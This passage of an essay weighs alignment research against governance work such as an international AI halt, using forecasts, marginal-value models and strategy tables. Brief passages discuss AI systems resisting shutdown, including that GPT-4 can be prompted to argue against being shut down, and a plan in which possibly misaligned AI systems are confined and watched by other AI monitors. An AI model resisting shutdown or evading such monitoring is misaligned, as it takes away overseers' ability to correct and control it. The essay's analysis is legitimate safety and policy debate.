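Supporters of a halt generally want it to allow time for alignment research. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would hold back superintelligence until people can develop it safely. They accept that it would give up America's technological lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and impose costs on industry, because they think racing is more dangerous. Like the halt MIRI proposes, it can end only if someone keeps doing the research.

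The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, worked out a detailed plan of this kind in *AI 2040* (2026), which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the scenario uses the delay. The two countries inspect each other's data centers and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people and set billions of them to work on alignment. Since these systems may be misaligned, people keep them in guarded data centers and have AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them.

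Alexander also explains why the countries can't take as long as they like:

- The agreement might collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the New START arms treaty between the US and Russia, suspended in 2023, ran out in 2026.
- Either side might secretly keep about 1.5% of its AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project of that size would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.
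- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so dangerous AI eventually becomes cheap enough to build almost anywhere.
- While people wait, they remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent.

If the agreement ends before researchers have made progress on alignment, it will only have postponed the disaster. Supporters of a halt therefore have a strong reason to keep funding alignment research. The time limit is also a problem for anyone who thinks alignment needs sixty years of work. The plan fits that work into a decade or so only if AI systems weak enough for people to contain can do most of it. Anyone who doubts this needs a much longer halt than the AI Futures Project thinks is safe to rely on.

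The timing of a pause matters too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), Alexander pointed out that alignment research benefits from having advanced models to experiment on, so a simple six-month pause doesn't make the best use of the time. A campaign for a halt also may not gain useful time. Karnofsky warned in *We're not ready* (2023) that advocates might get only a partial pause, with rules in some countries but not others, or a ban on large training runs that left companies free to improve their algorithms and accumulate hardware. When such a pause ended, progress could be much faster than it would have been without the pause.

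Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's creators individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that they assume the political change on which the rest of the plan depends. That would be a serious flaw in a forecast but is less serious in a recommendation. Still, people who want both alignment and governance work should make sure that some of their research would be useful without an agreement.

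Research can also help governments act. The head of CeSIA, despite believing that political will is the bottleneck, listed several kinds of research that contribute to it. One kind demonstrates dangers. CeSIA's head now tells policymakers in every presentation about an experiment on "agentic misalignment", meaning harmful behavior by AI systems that act on their own. Another kind turns general concern into specific requirements, for example by checking whether the danger thresholds that companies publish make sense. The list also includes a shared library of safety techniques that any company could adopt, from small Western firms to Chinese labs. A government could then require a technique without asking each company to invent it.

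### Governance without the pessimism

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, wrote in a comment that she agreed with *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* partly because alignment had turned out to be harder than people thought. This claim set off the exchange mentioned at the end of the previous section, in which a critic asked for her evidence. The critic said that language models could already reason about the world, make simple plans and understand the consequences of being shut down, yet didn't resist shutdown by default. They also generally did what people meant instead of carrying out commands too literally. The critic thought this differed from what many of the older arguments had predicted.

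One commenter wondered whether a language model would resist shutdown if someone prompted it to. The critic replied that people could build an AI that resisted, since they could tell GPT-4 to argue against being shut down, but that the difficulty of alignment depended on whether they could build a useful, general AI that didn't resist. Someone else objected that these models could barely pursue goals, so the older arguments didn't imply that they would resist. The commenters never agreed on what would count as evidence, and the behavior of GPT-4-generation models can't show how a much more capable system would behave.

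When another reader said that governance deserved priority either way, the critic explained how the aims of governance would differ. If alignment is very hard, the critic said, the most important work is probably creating ways to delay AI until people can be reasonably confident in it. If it is very easy, people should focus on stopping rogue actors from misusing AI and preventing uses that make a catastrophic war more likely. The critic's answer for the case where alignment is very hard is therefore close to MIRI's.

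These kinds of governance can conflict with each other. Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, sets out the conditions under which different plans make sense:

- A temporary moratorium suits a world where AI is very hard to control and safety research can progress without more capable systems.
- A plan in which the United States keeps a commanding lead needs either a large lead or AI that is easy to control.
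- A plan that spreads AI widely and strengthens society's defenses suits a world where much of the danger comes from a few people gaining too much power.

The moratorium requires tight control over who can build advanced AI, whereas the last plan works better when the technology spreads quickly. Two people could therefore both move from alignment research to governance and work against each other. Parikh's conditions also include how fast AI improves and how quickly secrets leak, so knowing how hard alignment is wouldn't be enough to choose a plan, though it would rule some out. For example, helping a careful country stay ahead would do little good if that country couldn't control the system it was about to build.

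Fear of concentrated power can lead someone to oppose any halt to AI development. Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a global pause was probably impossible. Even if it could be done, she thought it would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny too likely. MIRI could answer that even a high risk of tyranny is better than near-certain extinction. Only someone very pessimistic about alignment could give that answer, so the difficulty of alignment is central to this dispute.

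In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett worried that campaigning for a generic pause on AI could make an indefinite one more likely. He distinguished short-lived moratoriums, such as the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, from those that become indefinite bans. He considered an indefinite pause on AI somewhat plausible and expected it to be harmful overall. He recommended looking for other policies that would work better and do less damage.

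Governance can also become more attractive as technical solutions improve. The head of CeSIA quotes Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, as saying that five years earlier he thought solving misalignment would take an extraordinary new insight. Shlegeris said he could now list about forty measures, none of them especially hard, that would probably remove much of the problem, but that he had become drastically less hopeful about how many of these measures companies had the time or willingness to carry out.

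Ratings by the organization SaferAI support the same conclusion. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, while a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59%. Closing that 24-point gap would take no new discoveries, and a law could require companies to do it. The remaining 41 points are a reason to keep doing research, since no company has a practice that earns them.

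The table compares these positions with MIRI's. In it, *a* is the chance that alignment succeeds without a halt, *b* is the chance that it succeeds with one, and *h* is the chance of a halt. Very few of these people have put numbers on all three, so the entries are approximate.

| Position | *a* | *b* | *h* | Best use of the next person or dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift to governance (MIRI) | Very low | Higher, if the halt lasts long enough | Low, but more promising than other plans | Campaigning for a halt and preparing an off switch |
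| Stay in technical work | Uncertain, and high enough to be worth improving | Probably higher | Very low | Research that companies can use without a halt |
| Do both | Too low to rely on | Much higher, if research continues | Low, but effort can raise it | A mix of research and work to buy time |
| Governance without the pessimism | Fairly high | Not much higher, and a halt has dangers of its own | From unlikely to worryingly plausible | Preventing misuse, war and concentration of power |

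## Marginal value and average odds

Someone choosing a job needs to know how much one more person would change an effort's chance of success, not just how likely the whole effort is to succeed. Suppose a halt has a 5% chance of happening, and alignment has a 3% chance of succeeding without one. Those figures alone don't determine which effort would gain more from another person.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* concludes that additional effort does more good in advocacy than in research, and notes that US AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. If the two kinds of work were equally promising, equally valuable when they succeeded and subject to the same diminishing returns, an extra advocate might do 3.6 times as much good as an extra researcher. None of these conditions is obviously true, and the three simple models below help to test them. Their inputs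 are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones, so the exact results matter less than how they change with the inputs.

### The logistic curve

In the 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky explained why he wouldn't put more work into an almost hopeless project. Amber, an investor, wants a security expert called Coral to give some tips to the careless boss of a startup whose drones will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Amber argues that raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good.

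Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. The odds against this boss might start at 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice could improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but his chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If the project had a 15% chance, Coral thinks it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to get it to 30% or 80%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to about 47%, a gain roughly 80,000 times as large as the careless boss's.

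Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so if Coral is right, log-odds are the natural unit for measuring effort. When the chance of success is *p*, a small addition to the log-odds raises that chance by about *p*(1 − *p*) times the amount added. This multiplier is 0.25 at 50%, 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0196 at 2%. A project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds, which improves the odds by about 10%, therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points to a 50% chance, 0.5 points to a 5% chance and 0.2 points to a 2% chance.

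Low odds do count against a cause on this model, but the same small increase in log-odds adds only 2.4 times as much probability at 5% as at 2%. A dollar could easily raise the log-odds 2.4 times as much in one field as in another. Suppose $10 million would improve the odds of alignment by 30%, starting from a 2% chance, or the odds of a halt by 10%, starting from a 5% chance. The money would add 0.58 percentage points to the chance of alignment but only 0.47 to the chance of a halt, even though alignment starts out less likely.

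The curve is also symmetrical, so a small increase in log-odds adds as little to the probability of success at 98% as at 2%. Someone who used to think alignment was almost certain to succeed, and now gives it even odds, should want more alignment research than before. The value of further research starts to fall only when their estimate drops below 50%.

Coral has a particular reason to expect little from advice, because the boss lacks a skill, doesn't know it, and would resent being told. Alignment has no single person in that position, and nobody has shown that work on it improves the odds by a steady proportion. A new approach might multiply the odds by a hundred, while the tenth paper on an old approach might not change them.

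The model also uses a single 2% chance of success for a project, which may be an average over very different possibilities. Perhaps there is a 4% chance that alignment is a coin flip and a 96% chance that it is hopeless. The overall chance is still 2%, but extra effort helps only in the coin-flip case. A unit of log-odds in that case is worth 4% of 0.25, or 0.01, about half of what the curve gives for a simple 2%.

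Yudkowsky proposed raising the log-odds of survival as a goal. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* presents this as a solution to a motivation problem. People may give up if they don't believe they can make survival likely, but they can still believe that their actions raise its log-odds, which Yudkowsky calls "dignity".

Measuring progress in log-odds of survival seems harmless as encouragement, but it can mislead people choosing between projects. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival. One project would certainly raise it to 2%. Another has a 10% chance of raising it to 20% and otherwise does nothing, which gives an average of 2.9%. The second project is better for survival, but it adds only 0.32 to the log-odds on average, while the first adds 0.70. A campaign for a halt is much more like the second project, so someone who took log-odds literally would undervalue it.

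### Not knowing how hard the problem is

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, offers a model for people who can't estimate the odds of success at all. In this model, work on a problem yields nothing until it reaches a threshold, at which point the problem is completely solved. People don't know where the threshold is, perhaps not even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 person-years, should have more than a 30% chance of containing the threshold.

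He suggests approximating such cases by spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest plausible difficulty. If those limits are *x* and *y* person-years, the chance that *z* person-years will be enough is log(*z*/*x*) divided by log(*y*/*x*).

Suppose alignment takes somewhere between 1,000 and 10 million person-years, and researchers have done 10,000. This range has four tenfold bands with a 25% chance each, so it passes the test. The work so far covers the first band, so it had a 25% chance of being enough. Doubling the total would cover another 0.3 of a band, which adds 7.5 percentage points to that chance. The table shows what happens if both ends of the range are multiplied by 10, and then by 100.

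| Possible difficulty, in person-years | Chance that the first 10,000 would be enough | Added by the next 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 to 10 million | 25% | 7.5 points |
| 10,000 to 100 million | 0% | 7.5 points |
| 100,000 to 1 billion | 0% | 0 points |

The next 10,000 person-years are worth exactly as much in the middle row as in the top row, even though all the work so far in the middle row had no chance of success. In the top row, each past person-year added on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of a solution, and the next one adds about 1 in 92,000. In the middle row, the average is zero, but the next person-year still adds about 1 in 92,000.

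The 25% is an estimate from before the work began. Researchers can see that they haven't solved alignment, so they should rule out the band they have covered and spread its probability over the others. That raises the value of the next doubling in the top row to 10 points. In the middle row it stays at 7.5, because nobody expected success by now. So making the problem ten times harder reduces the value of the next doubling by only a quarter.

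In the bottom row, the field has no chance until it reaches 100,000 person-years. The remaining 90,000 person-years would take 3,000 people working on alignment 30 years. Pessimists of this kind have good reason to want a halt, since a few more researchers won't get the field to the threshold before someone builds a dangerous system.

People often reason from a single best guess of the difficulty, which can mislead both optimists and pessimists. Someone who feels sure that alignment takes 15,000 person-years, and expects the field to reach 12,000 in time, will think that another 4,000 would be enough to solve it. Someone who feels sure that it takes a million will think those 4,000 are worthless. Under the uncertainty in the top row, an extra 4,000 person-years would raise the chance of success by about 4 percentage points, given that the first 10,000 failed. The more orders of magnitude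 the range of possible difficulties covers, the less likely it is that any particular addition of effort will be the one that succeeds.

In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt turned this into a formula for tractability, *p*/ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is the work done so far and *p* is the chance of a solution by the time the total reaches *y*. If a solution is certain by the time the total has grown a thousandfold, the tractability is 0.14. If the total has to grow a millionfold, the tractability is 0.07. Two people who hold these estimates should therefore disagree about the value of the next dollar by only a factor of two, although their estimates of the total work differ by a factor of a thousand.

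Even a notoriously difficult problem can then be a good investment. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumed a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times the amount already spent. He estimated that each extra dollar would bring society about $22 in benefits.

The formula breaks down in two situations. A problem may be impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, in which case *p* is close to zero. Or it may be solvable but not soon, like sending people to other stars, in which case a little more work now couldn't solve it. People who are very pessimistic about alignment usually believe it is in one of these situations, so the model can't refute them. It does show that either belief is much stronger than "alignment is harder than people think".

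*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for problems in general. It starts with a problem that people have a 10% chance of solving if they double the resources. A problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance. The essay argues that most problems people can solve in theory are at least that tractable. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but people rarely find important, neglected problems that are so easy. That leaves a range of about a hundredfold.

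Anyone who thinks alignment is a thousand times less tractable than a halt therefore needs a special reason. The essay accepts three: returns may be far from logarithmic, the problem may be unsolvable in theory, or nobody may have a plan of attack. One commenter connected the third reason to a statement by MIRI's Rob Bensinger that MIRI saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem. If MIRI is right, alignment could fall outside the range. Even within the range, a hundredfold difference in tractability would matter far more than the ratio of 3.6 researchers to each advocate.

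Commenters also disagreed about how much to infer from failure. Their example was a high school student who has spent 100 hours on a math problem without solving it. One commenter thought the student might reasonably have less than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, if they had exhausted every tool they knew and couldn't learn any new ones. Another kept changing their mind, but suspected that an academic field working on alignment was less likely to get stuck like that, because it can find new material. MIRI's critics and defenders have much the same disagreement about how much its lack of progress shows.

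### Hard problem or bad approach?

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026), an economics paper, studies how to respond when failure has more than one explanation. A solver pays a fixed cost to think of each new approach and divides a limited amount of effort among the approaches found so far. A valid approach eventually works, quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard, while a flawed one never does. The solver doesn't know which approaches are valid or how hard the problem is.

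A solver who knew the difficulty would do best to work on each approach for a set time and then drop it for good. When the difficulty is unknown, the best strategy includes returning to approaches that looked like failures.

In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid and the problem is as likely to be hard as easy. The solver gives up on the first approach after about one unit of time, when the chance that it is valid has fallen to 41%. The second approach then fails for just as long. The chance that the problem is hard has now risen to 69%, and the chance that the first approach is valid has recovered slightly, to 43%, because its slow progress is more likely to be due to the problem's difficulty. The solver then works on both approaches for a while before looking for a third.

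MIRI was in a similar position in 2020, when Soares couldn't tell why its research had failed. If other people's approaches have also failed since then, alignment is probably harder than it looked. But those failures also make MIRI's own failure weaker evidence that its particular approach was wrong.

How long to keep looking for new approaches depends on what "hard" means. If hard problems only take longer to solve, Wu's solver never stops looking, even if they wouldn't have started had they known the problem was hard. After enough failure, the solver concludes that every approach so far was flawed. Work on a flawed approach gives no evidence about the problem's difficulty, so the solver's estimate of the difficulty gradually returns to its initial value, and a new approach seems worth trying again. If "hard" means impossible, the solver tries at most a certain number of new approaches,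 then keeps working on the old ones.

Wu's solver has no deadline and nothing else to work on, so we can't use the paper to decide whether an alignment researcher should persist. A researcher who could work on a treaty instead has a reason to stop much sooner.

### Adding the chance of a halt

A solution to alignment and a halt aren't worth the same amount, because a halt still has to lead to something good. With *a* and *b* again standing for alignment's chances without and with a halt, and *h* for the chance of a halt, the overall chance of success is:

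P = (1 − *h*)*a* + *hb*

If *a* is 3% and *h* is 5%, as at the start of this comparison, and a halt would raise the chance of alignment to 40%, then P is 4.85%. Adding one percentage point to *a* raises P by 0.95 points, because the improvement matters only if there is no halt. Adding one point to *h* raises P by only 0.37 points, the difference between *b* and *a*, even though the halt has the better odds. So governance work raises P more if it raises *h* by more than about 2.6 times as much as the same effort in research would raise *a*.

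The exchange rate hardly depends on how unlikely a halt is. If *h* were 0.1% instead of 5%, the rate would be 2.7. Anyone who dismisses the campaign because a halt has only a 0.1% chance must therefore also argue that campaigning would barely change that chance.

The logistic curve provides one argument for that. If effort multiplies odds, governance has to add about 1.6 times as many log-odds as research does at *h* = 5%, and about 79 times as many at *h* = 0.1%. So whether the long odds matter depends largely on whether political effort adds percentage points or multiplies odds, and nobody knows which it does for a worldwide halt.

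Pessimism about alignment also affects the exchange rate less than one might expect. If success means avoiding AI takeover, Greenblatt's first estimates in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* put *a* at 55% in roughly today's world and *b* at 93% under a strong international agreement. The gap between them is almost the same as between the pessimist's 3% and 40%, so the exchange rate barely changes. The comparison is imperfect because Greenblatt's agreement involves a slowdown rather than an indefinite halt, and he later estimated a higher risk under it.

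| View, with *h* at 5% | *a* | *b* | Points of *h* worth one point of *a* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment is hard, but a halt gives it a good chance | 3% | 40% | 2.6 |
| Greenblatt's first estimates | 55% | 93% | 2.5 |
| Greenblatt's later estimate for the agreement | 55% | 81% | 3.7 |
| Alignment is hard even with a halt | 3% | 5% | 48 |
| The same, but a halt that lasts counts as success | 3% | 52.5% | 1.9 |

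### When even a halt is not enough

Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible can't justify a halt by the research it would allow. If a guaranteed halt would raise the chance of success only from 3% to 5%, then to be equally valuable, governance work would have to raise *h* by about 48 times as much as research would raise *a*.

They can justify it if survival without superintelligence counts as success. Suppose a halt has a 50% chance of lasting indefinitely, and alignment has a 5% chance of succeeding if the halt ends. Then *b* is 52.5%, and a point of *a* is worth only 1.9 points of *h*. This pessimist has a better reason to campaign than the one who expects a halt to give researchers a 40% chance.

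MIRI would value survival without superintelligence less than survival with aligned superintelligence, since it thinks that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy. If the first outcome is worth half as much as the second, the exchange rate is 3.9, which is still far better than 48. The formula also assigns no value to delay, so a halt that collapses after thirty years and ends in disaster counts as zero, even though billions of people would have had thirty more years to live.

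For extreme pessimists, then, a treaty's protection of research matters less than whether governments a century from now keep enforcing it.

### Where the formula goes wrong

In the formula, research and governance are separate ways to change *a* and *h*. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that the effect of research depends on governance. Without regulation, companies can choose whether to use the results of safety research. Careful companies slow down to use them and reckless ones that ignore them pull ahead, so the leading company is more likely to be reckless. More research could then lower *a*. This argument assumes that safety techniques slow down the companies that adopt them, but a technique that makes a model easier to sell would speed them up. Still, if the argument is right even some of the time, an extra researcher is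 worth more when a law makes companies use the results.

Research may also leave *a* almost unchanged because AI companies would have funded it anyway. According to *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, these companies fund safety work until another dollar of it brings them no more commercial benefit than another dollar spent on capabilities, so they have their own reason to pay for commercially useful safety work, such as training a model not to take harmful actions. Someone who takes that job adds roughly nothing, however valuable the work is as a whole, though the essay says a person who really cares about safety probably does it better. This doesn't apply to research that no company has a reason to fund.

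Governance work can also do good without making a halt more likely. A law that forces every company to use an existing safeguard improves the outcome when AI development continues, so in the formula it raises *a*, as alignment research does. The figure of 2.6 applies only to campaigns for a halt.

A partial pause of the kind Karnofsky warned about could even make alignment less likely to succeed. In that case *b* is lower than *a*, and a successful campaign does harm.

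### Thresholds in politics

All three models are least reliable for politics. The Global Priorities Project's essay mentions political lobbying as a possible problem of unknown difficulty. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt extends the idea to whole fields with many separate problems, including lobbying for a range of related policies. He expects each doubling of resources to produce the same benefit, because people take the cheapest opportunities first. This fits the record in drug development, where US approvals have risen roughly linearly while research spending has grown exponentially.

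A lobby with fifty small bills to pass can expect something similar. A halt is one enormous change, and some of what it requires is known in advance, such as the two-thirds vote the US Senate needs to approve a treaty. A campaign that raises support from 10 senators to 20 still can't pass the treaty, but if 60 already agreed, seven more votes would be decisive. Cotton-Barratt's first essay allows for this kind of case. On its account, if a task includes a large, predictable amount of work, its difficulty can't be lower than that amount, so early effort has little chance of finishing the job.

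One commenter on the hundredfold claim gave COVID vaccines as an example. When the virus emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would give the world an appreciable chance of a solution, but going from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't, because distribution to billions of people costs far more than that. The commenter added that early work is often valuable because it attracts later spending. Similarly, the value of an early campaign for a halt has to come from the supporters, money and draft laws it leaves to a later one.

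A young field might yield more than that. Cotton-Barratt cites a study in which the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root, which rises faster, in new ones. However, another commenter on the hundredfold claim thought very neglected problems often have hidden barriers, or too few organizations to use extra money well. Campaigning for a halt is new enough that either point could apply.

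Past results are little help in choosing between these possibilities. MIRI told the reader who asked about its "home runs" that it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before, so its earlier projects, apart from the publicity around its book, were a poor guide. Even someone who accepts every number in the formula has to guess how much a dollar of campaigning would change *h*.

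## Which level of difficulty to plan for

The calculations in the previous section mostly used a single estimate of alignment's chance of success, but most people are unsure how hard alignment is and think several levels of difficulty are possible. Someone might think that alignment is probably very hard, but that their own work could make a difference only if alignment is moderately hard. They then have to choose between preparing for the scenario they think is most likely and the one where their work would make the most difference.

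### Affectable worlds

The second choice has a name, planning for "affectable worlds", which are the scenarios where people's decisions have the greatest effect on the outcome. A planner finds them by multiplying three numbers:

Expected value = probability of the scenario × value of the intervention in that scenario × tractability of the intervention

This reasoning favors planning for tractable alignment, the fourth view on the spectrum from strong alignment by default to intractable alignment. If intelligence brings good behavior with it, special effort on alignment is wasted. If market incentives and ordinary caution are enough, extra effort adds a little safety, with diminishing returns. If alignment is intractable, safety depends entirely on restrictions that governments would struggle to agree on and enforce. If alignment is tractable, special effort is necessary and likely to be enough,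 so research funding, liability law and more careful habits inside companies could determine the outcome.

A planner can therefore put the probability that alignment is tractable slightly below 50% and still base most of their decisions on that scenario. The table illustrates this with invented figures. Every avoided catastrophe counts as equally valuable, so the third column measures benefit as the percentage points that a fixed budget would add to humanity's chance of survival if the scenario were true.

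| Planner and scenario | Probability | Points added if true | Expected points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate planner, tractable alignment | 45% | 2 | 0.90 |
| Moderate planner, intractable alignment | 15% | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Pessimist, tractable alignment | 5% | 2 | 0.10 |
| Pessimist, intractable alignment | 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The moderate planner should clearly work on the tractable scenario. The pessimist uses the same formula and tractability estimates, but should work towards a halt. With these figures, the two scenarios deserve equal attention when the intractable one is four times as likely. So the argument can't persuade someone at MIRI to go back to research unless they accept a much higher probability that alignment is tractable, or a much lower estimate of what political work can achieve.

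The case for affectable worlds depends heavily on that second estimate. If a budget spent on a halt did as much good in the intractable scenario as the same budget does in the tractable one, the planner should prepare for whichever scenario is more likely. The case therefore rests as much on a claim about politics as on one about alignment.

### Piling up optimistic assumptions

Yudkowsky has answered a cruder version of this argument. Someone with a clever scheme for saving the world that will almost certainly fail may reason that everyone dies if it fails, so only the scenarios where it works contain anything worth having, and they should act as if it will work.

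Yudkowsky thinks this misjudges the scenarios in which people survive. In his view, the survivors kept working on the situation as it really is, so they were ready to use an unforeseen "miracle" when it came. Like Christiano, he thinks anyone who bets on one particular lucky break will probably pick the wrong one.

He also thinks people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well suppose that it isn't. He says an expected-value argument could justify staking everything on something improbable at most once. Suppose a plan needs today's training methods to keep working, AI to improve gradually, companies to adopt whatever researchers find, and governments to pass moderate laws. If each has an independent 60% chance, there is about a 13% chance that all four will happen. Someone who considers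 these conditions one at a time may never notice that they are planning for a world they think is unlikely.

Finally, he expects such schemes to do harm, because they take people and money away from more realistic efforts and their inventors tend to dismiss objections by saying that we are all doomed anyway. MIRI took the same position when it explained its turn to policy, saying that it would be a mistake to give up, but also a mistake to keep adding optimistic assumptions until one was mentally living in a more hopeful world than the real one.

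Yudkowsky's objection is a good reply to someone who is 95% sure that alignment is intractable and pretends otherwise. It doesn't refute the moderate planner in the table, who isn't pretending and weights every scenario by its probability. It applies to that planner only if their 45% is too high, perhaps because they forgot to multiply the probabilities of the assumptions behind it.

The harder case is a pessimist who thinks a halt is nearly impossible. With a 5% chance that alignment is tractable and a 90% chance that it isn't, the formula still favors the tractable scenario if effort does more than 18 times as much good there. But the pessimist would then be relying on an estimate of what their work could achieve in a scenario they think is very unlikely, and people have an incentive to make such estimates generous. Yudkowsky, who is very wary of these estimates, says that if a plan in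 a field like this one seems at first to have a 40% chance of working, its real chance is about zero. That is surely too strong as a general rule, but it is reasonable to discount the estimates somewhat.

Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, takes a position between these two. In a card game like Magic, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game, and a good player prepares to use one if it comes. Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, framed in a more motivating way, and also rejects conditioning on one unlikely scheme. Unlike a player who knows which cards are in the deck, nobody has a list of the ways to survive AI, so playing to one's outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for them, whether they are alignment strategies, exceptional researchers or policies that buy time.

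So planners are right to plan for the scenario they can affect if they find it reasonably likely after counting every assumption, and if the plan would do little damage if they are wrong. The second condition matters most in policy. The less likely the scenario, the more they should prefer work that would also help in the likelier one.

### What governance has to do in each case

The main task of governance depends on how difficult alignment is. The time available for that task also depends on the speed of the "takeoff", AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

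| Difficulty | Main task of governance | If takeoff is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training produces aligned systems | Get people and AI systems to cooperate under agreed rules | Governance soon stops mattering, because AI systems replace or improve human institutions |
| Alignment takes work, but people can develop the methods | Make sure that every early advanced system goes through a robust alignment process | Standards, monitoring and norms have to be in place beforehand |
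| Only systems with proven alignment are safe, and nobody can yet build one | Prevent almost all early attempts | Everything useful has to happen beforehand, perhaps through intensive monitoring or limits on computing power |

In the last case, a slow takeoff would leave some chance of policing dangerous projects while other AI work continued. The harder alignment is or the faster takeoff is, the more of the useful work has to happen before advanced AI exists.

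Hard alignment and fast takeoff probably go together. The sharp left turn, a sudden jump in ability that many pessimists expect, would cause both. Alignment could also be hard if takeoff is slow. For example, progress might stall for years until someone finds a new approach that is hard to align but improves slowly. But the scenarios in which a government most needs to stop development are mostly the ones where it would have the least time to react.

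Measures that help at one level of difficulty can do harm at another. Much of today's governance work is useful if alignment is fairly easy and takeoff is slow, but irrelevant or even harmful if alignment is hard and takeoff is fast. Suppose a law lets companies release any system that passes a set of alignment tests. If alignment is moderately hard, the law makes careless companies do the necessary work. If it is very hard, dangerous systems pass, and everyone worries less about them because they passed. A halt, by contrast, could do harm if alignment is only moderately hard, because an incomplete halt could hold back the careful companies and leave the work to others.

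Adding such harms to the earlier table changes its results. If a campaign for a halt would lower survival by one point in the tractable scenario, the moderate planner should expect the campaign to do harm (−0.38 points), while the pessimist should still expect it to do good (+0.40). If alignment research would reduce survival by 0.2 points in the intractable scenario, because it makes dangerous systems look safe, the pessimist should expect the research to do slight harm (−0.08), while the moderate planner's estimate barely changes. The two planners can therefore agree about the effects of every policy in every scenario and still each expect the other's work to do harm.

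Some measures are useful at every level of difficulty. Governments can monitor computing power and AI capabilities so they can respond, AI companies can improve their computer security, and the field can build norms for developing and testing new systems carefully. A planner who doesn't know how hard alignment is has good reason to start with these measures, though they won't be enough if it is very hard.

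### Three strategies compared

Most advocacy on advanced AI assumes one of three broad strategies. Under cooperative development, national and international rules favor trustworthy developers, who use aligned AI to build defenses before dangerous AI spreads. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and tries to develop advanced AI before its rivals do. A global moratorium slows or stops frontier development to gain time.

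The table shows which strategy is best at different levels of difficulty and different times until AI could fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. The boundaries are rough and based on judgment rather than measurement.

| Difficulty | Less than 5 years | 5 to 20 years | More than 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if the time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
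| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger institutions, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

Racing makes some sense when alignment is easy and time is short, because the winner could use its system to limit misuse by others, but it makes no sense if the winner couldn't control the system. Even when alignment is very hard, a moratorium isn't the favored strategy if advanced AI is more than twenty years away, because researchers might make a breakthrough before then and people would benefit from weaker AI in the meantime. This fits the distinction between intrinsic and in-time difficulty, since a very hard problem calls for a halt only if there isn't enough time to solve it.

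The comparison makes the large assumptions that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that the planner starts out roughly indifferent between them. Cooperative development looks easiest to get governments to adopt, because they have already started on it with reporting requirements and AI safety institutes. Strategic advantage looks second easiest and a moratorium hardest. The table doesn't account for these differences, so it can help someone decide which strategy to hope for, but not which to work on.

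A less effective strategy can add nearly as much to the chance of success as a more effective one if it is more likely to happen. The pessimist from the previous section gives alignment a 3% chance without a halt and 40% with one. If a moratorium has a 1% chance of happening, it adds 0.37 percentage points to the chance of success. If cooperative development has a 30% chance of happening and would raise alignment's chance only from 3% to 4%, it adds 0.30 points, even though the moratorium is the only strategy in its cell of the table.

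The strategies also differ in how easily governments could switch to another one. They could move from cooperative development to a moratorium by gradually tightening the rules, or to strategic advantage by taking over the leading projects. After starting an arms race, they would find it very hard to return to cooperation. They could end a moratorium and return to cooperative development, but they would risk the rapid catch-up that Karnofsky warned about. This flexibility favors cooperative development for anyone who is unsure how hard alignment is. But if advanced AI is close, waiting to find out may leave too little time for a moratorium to work.

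### Evidence from automated alignment research

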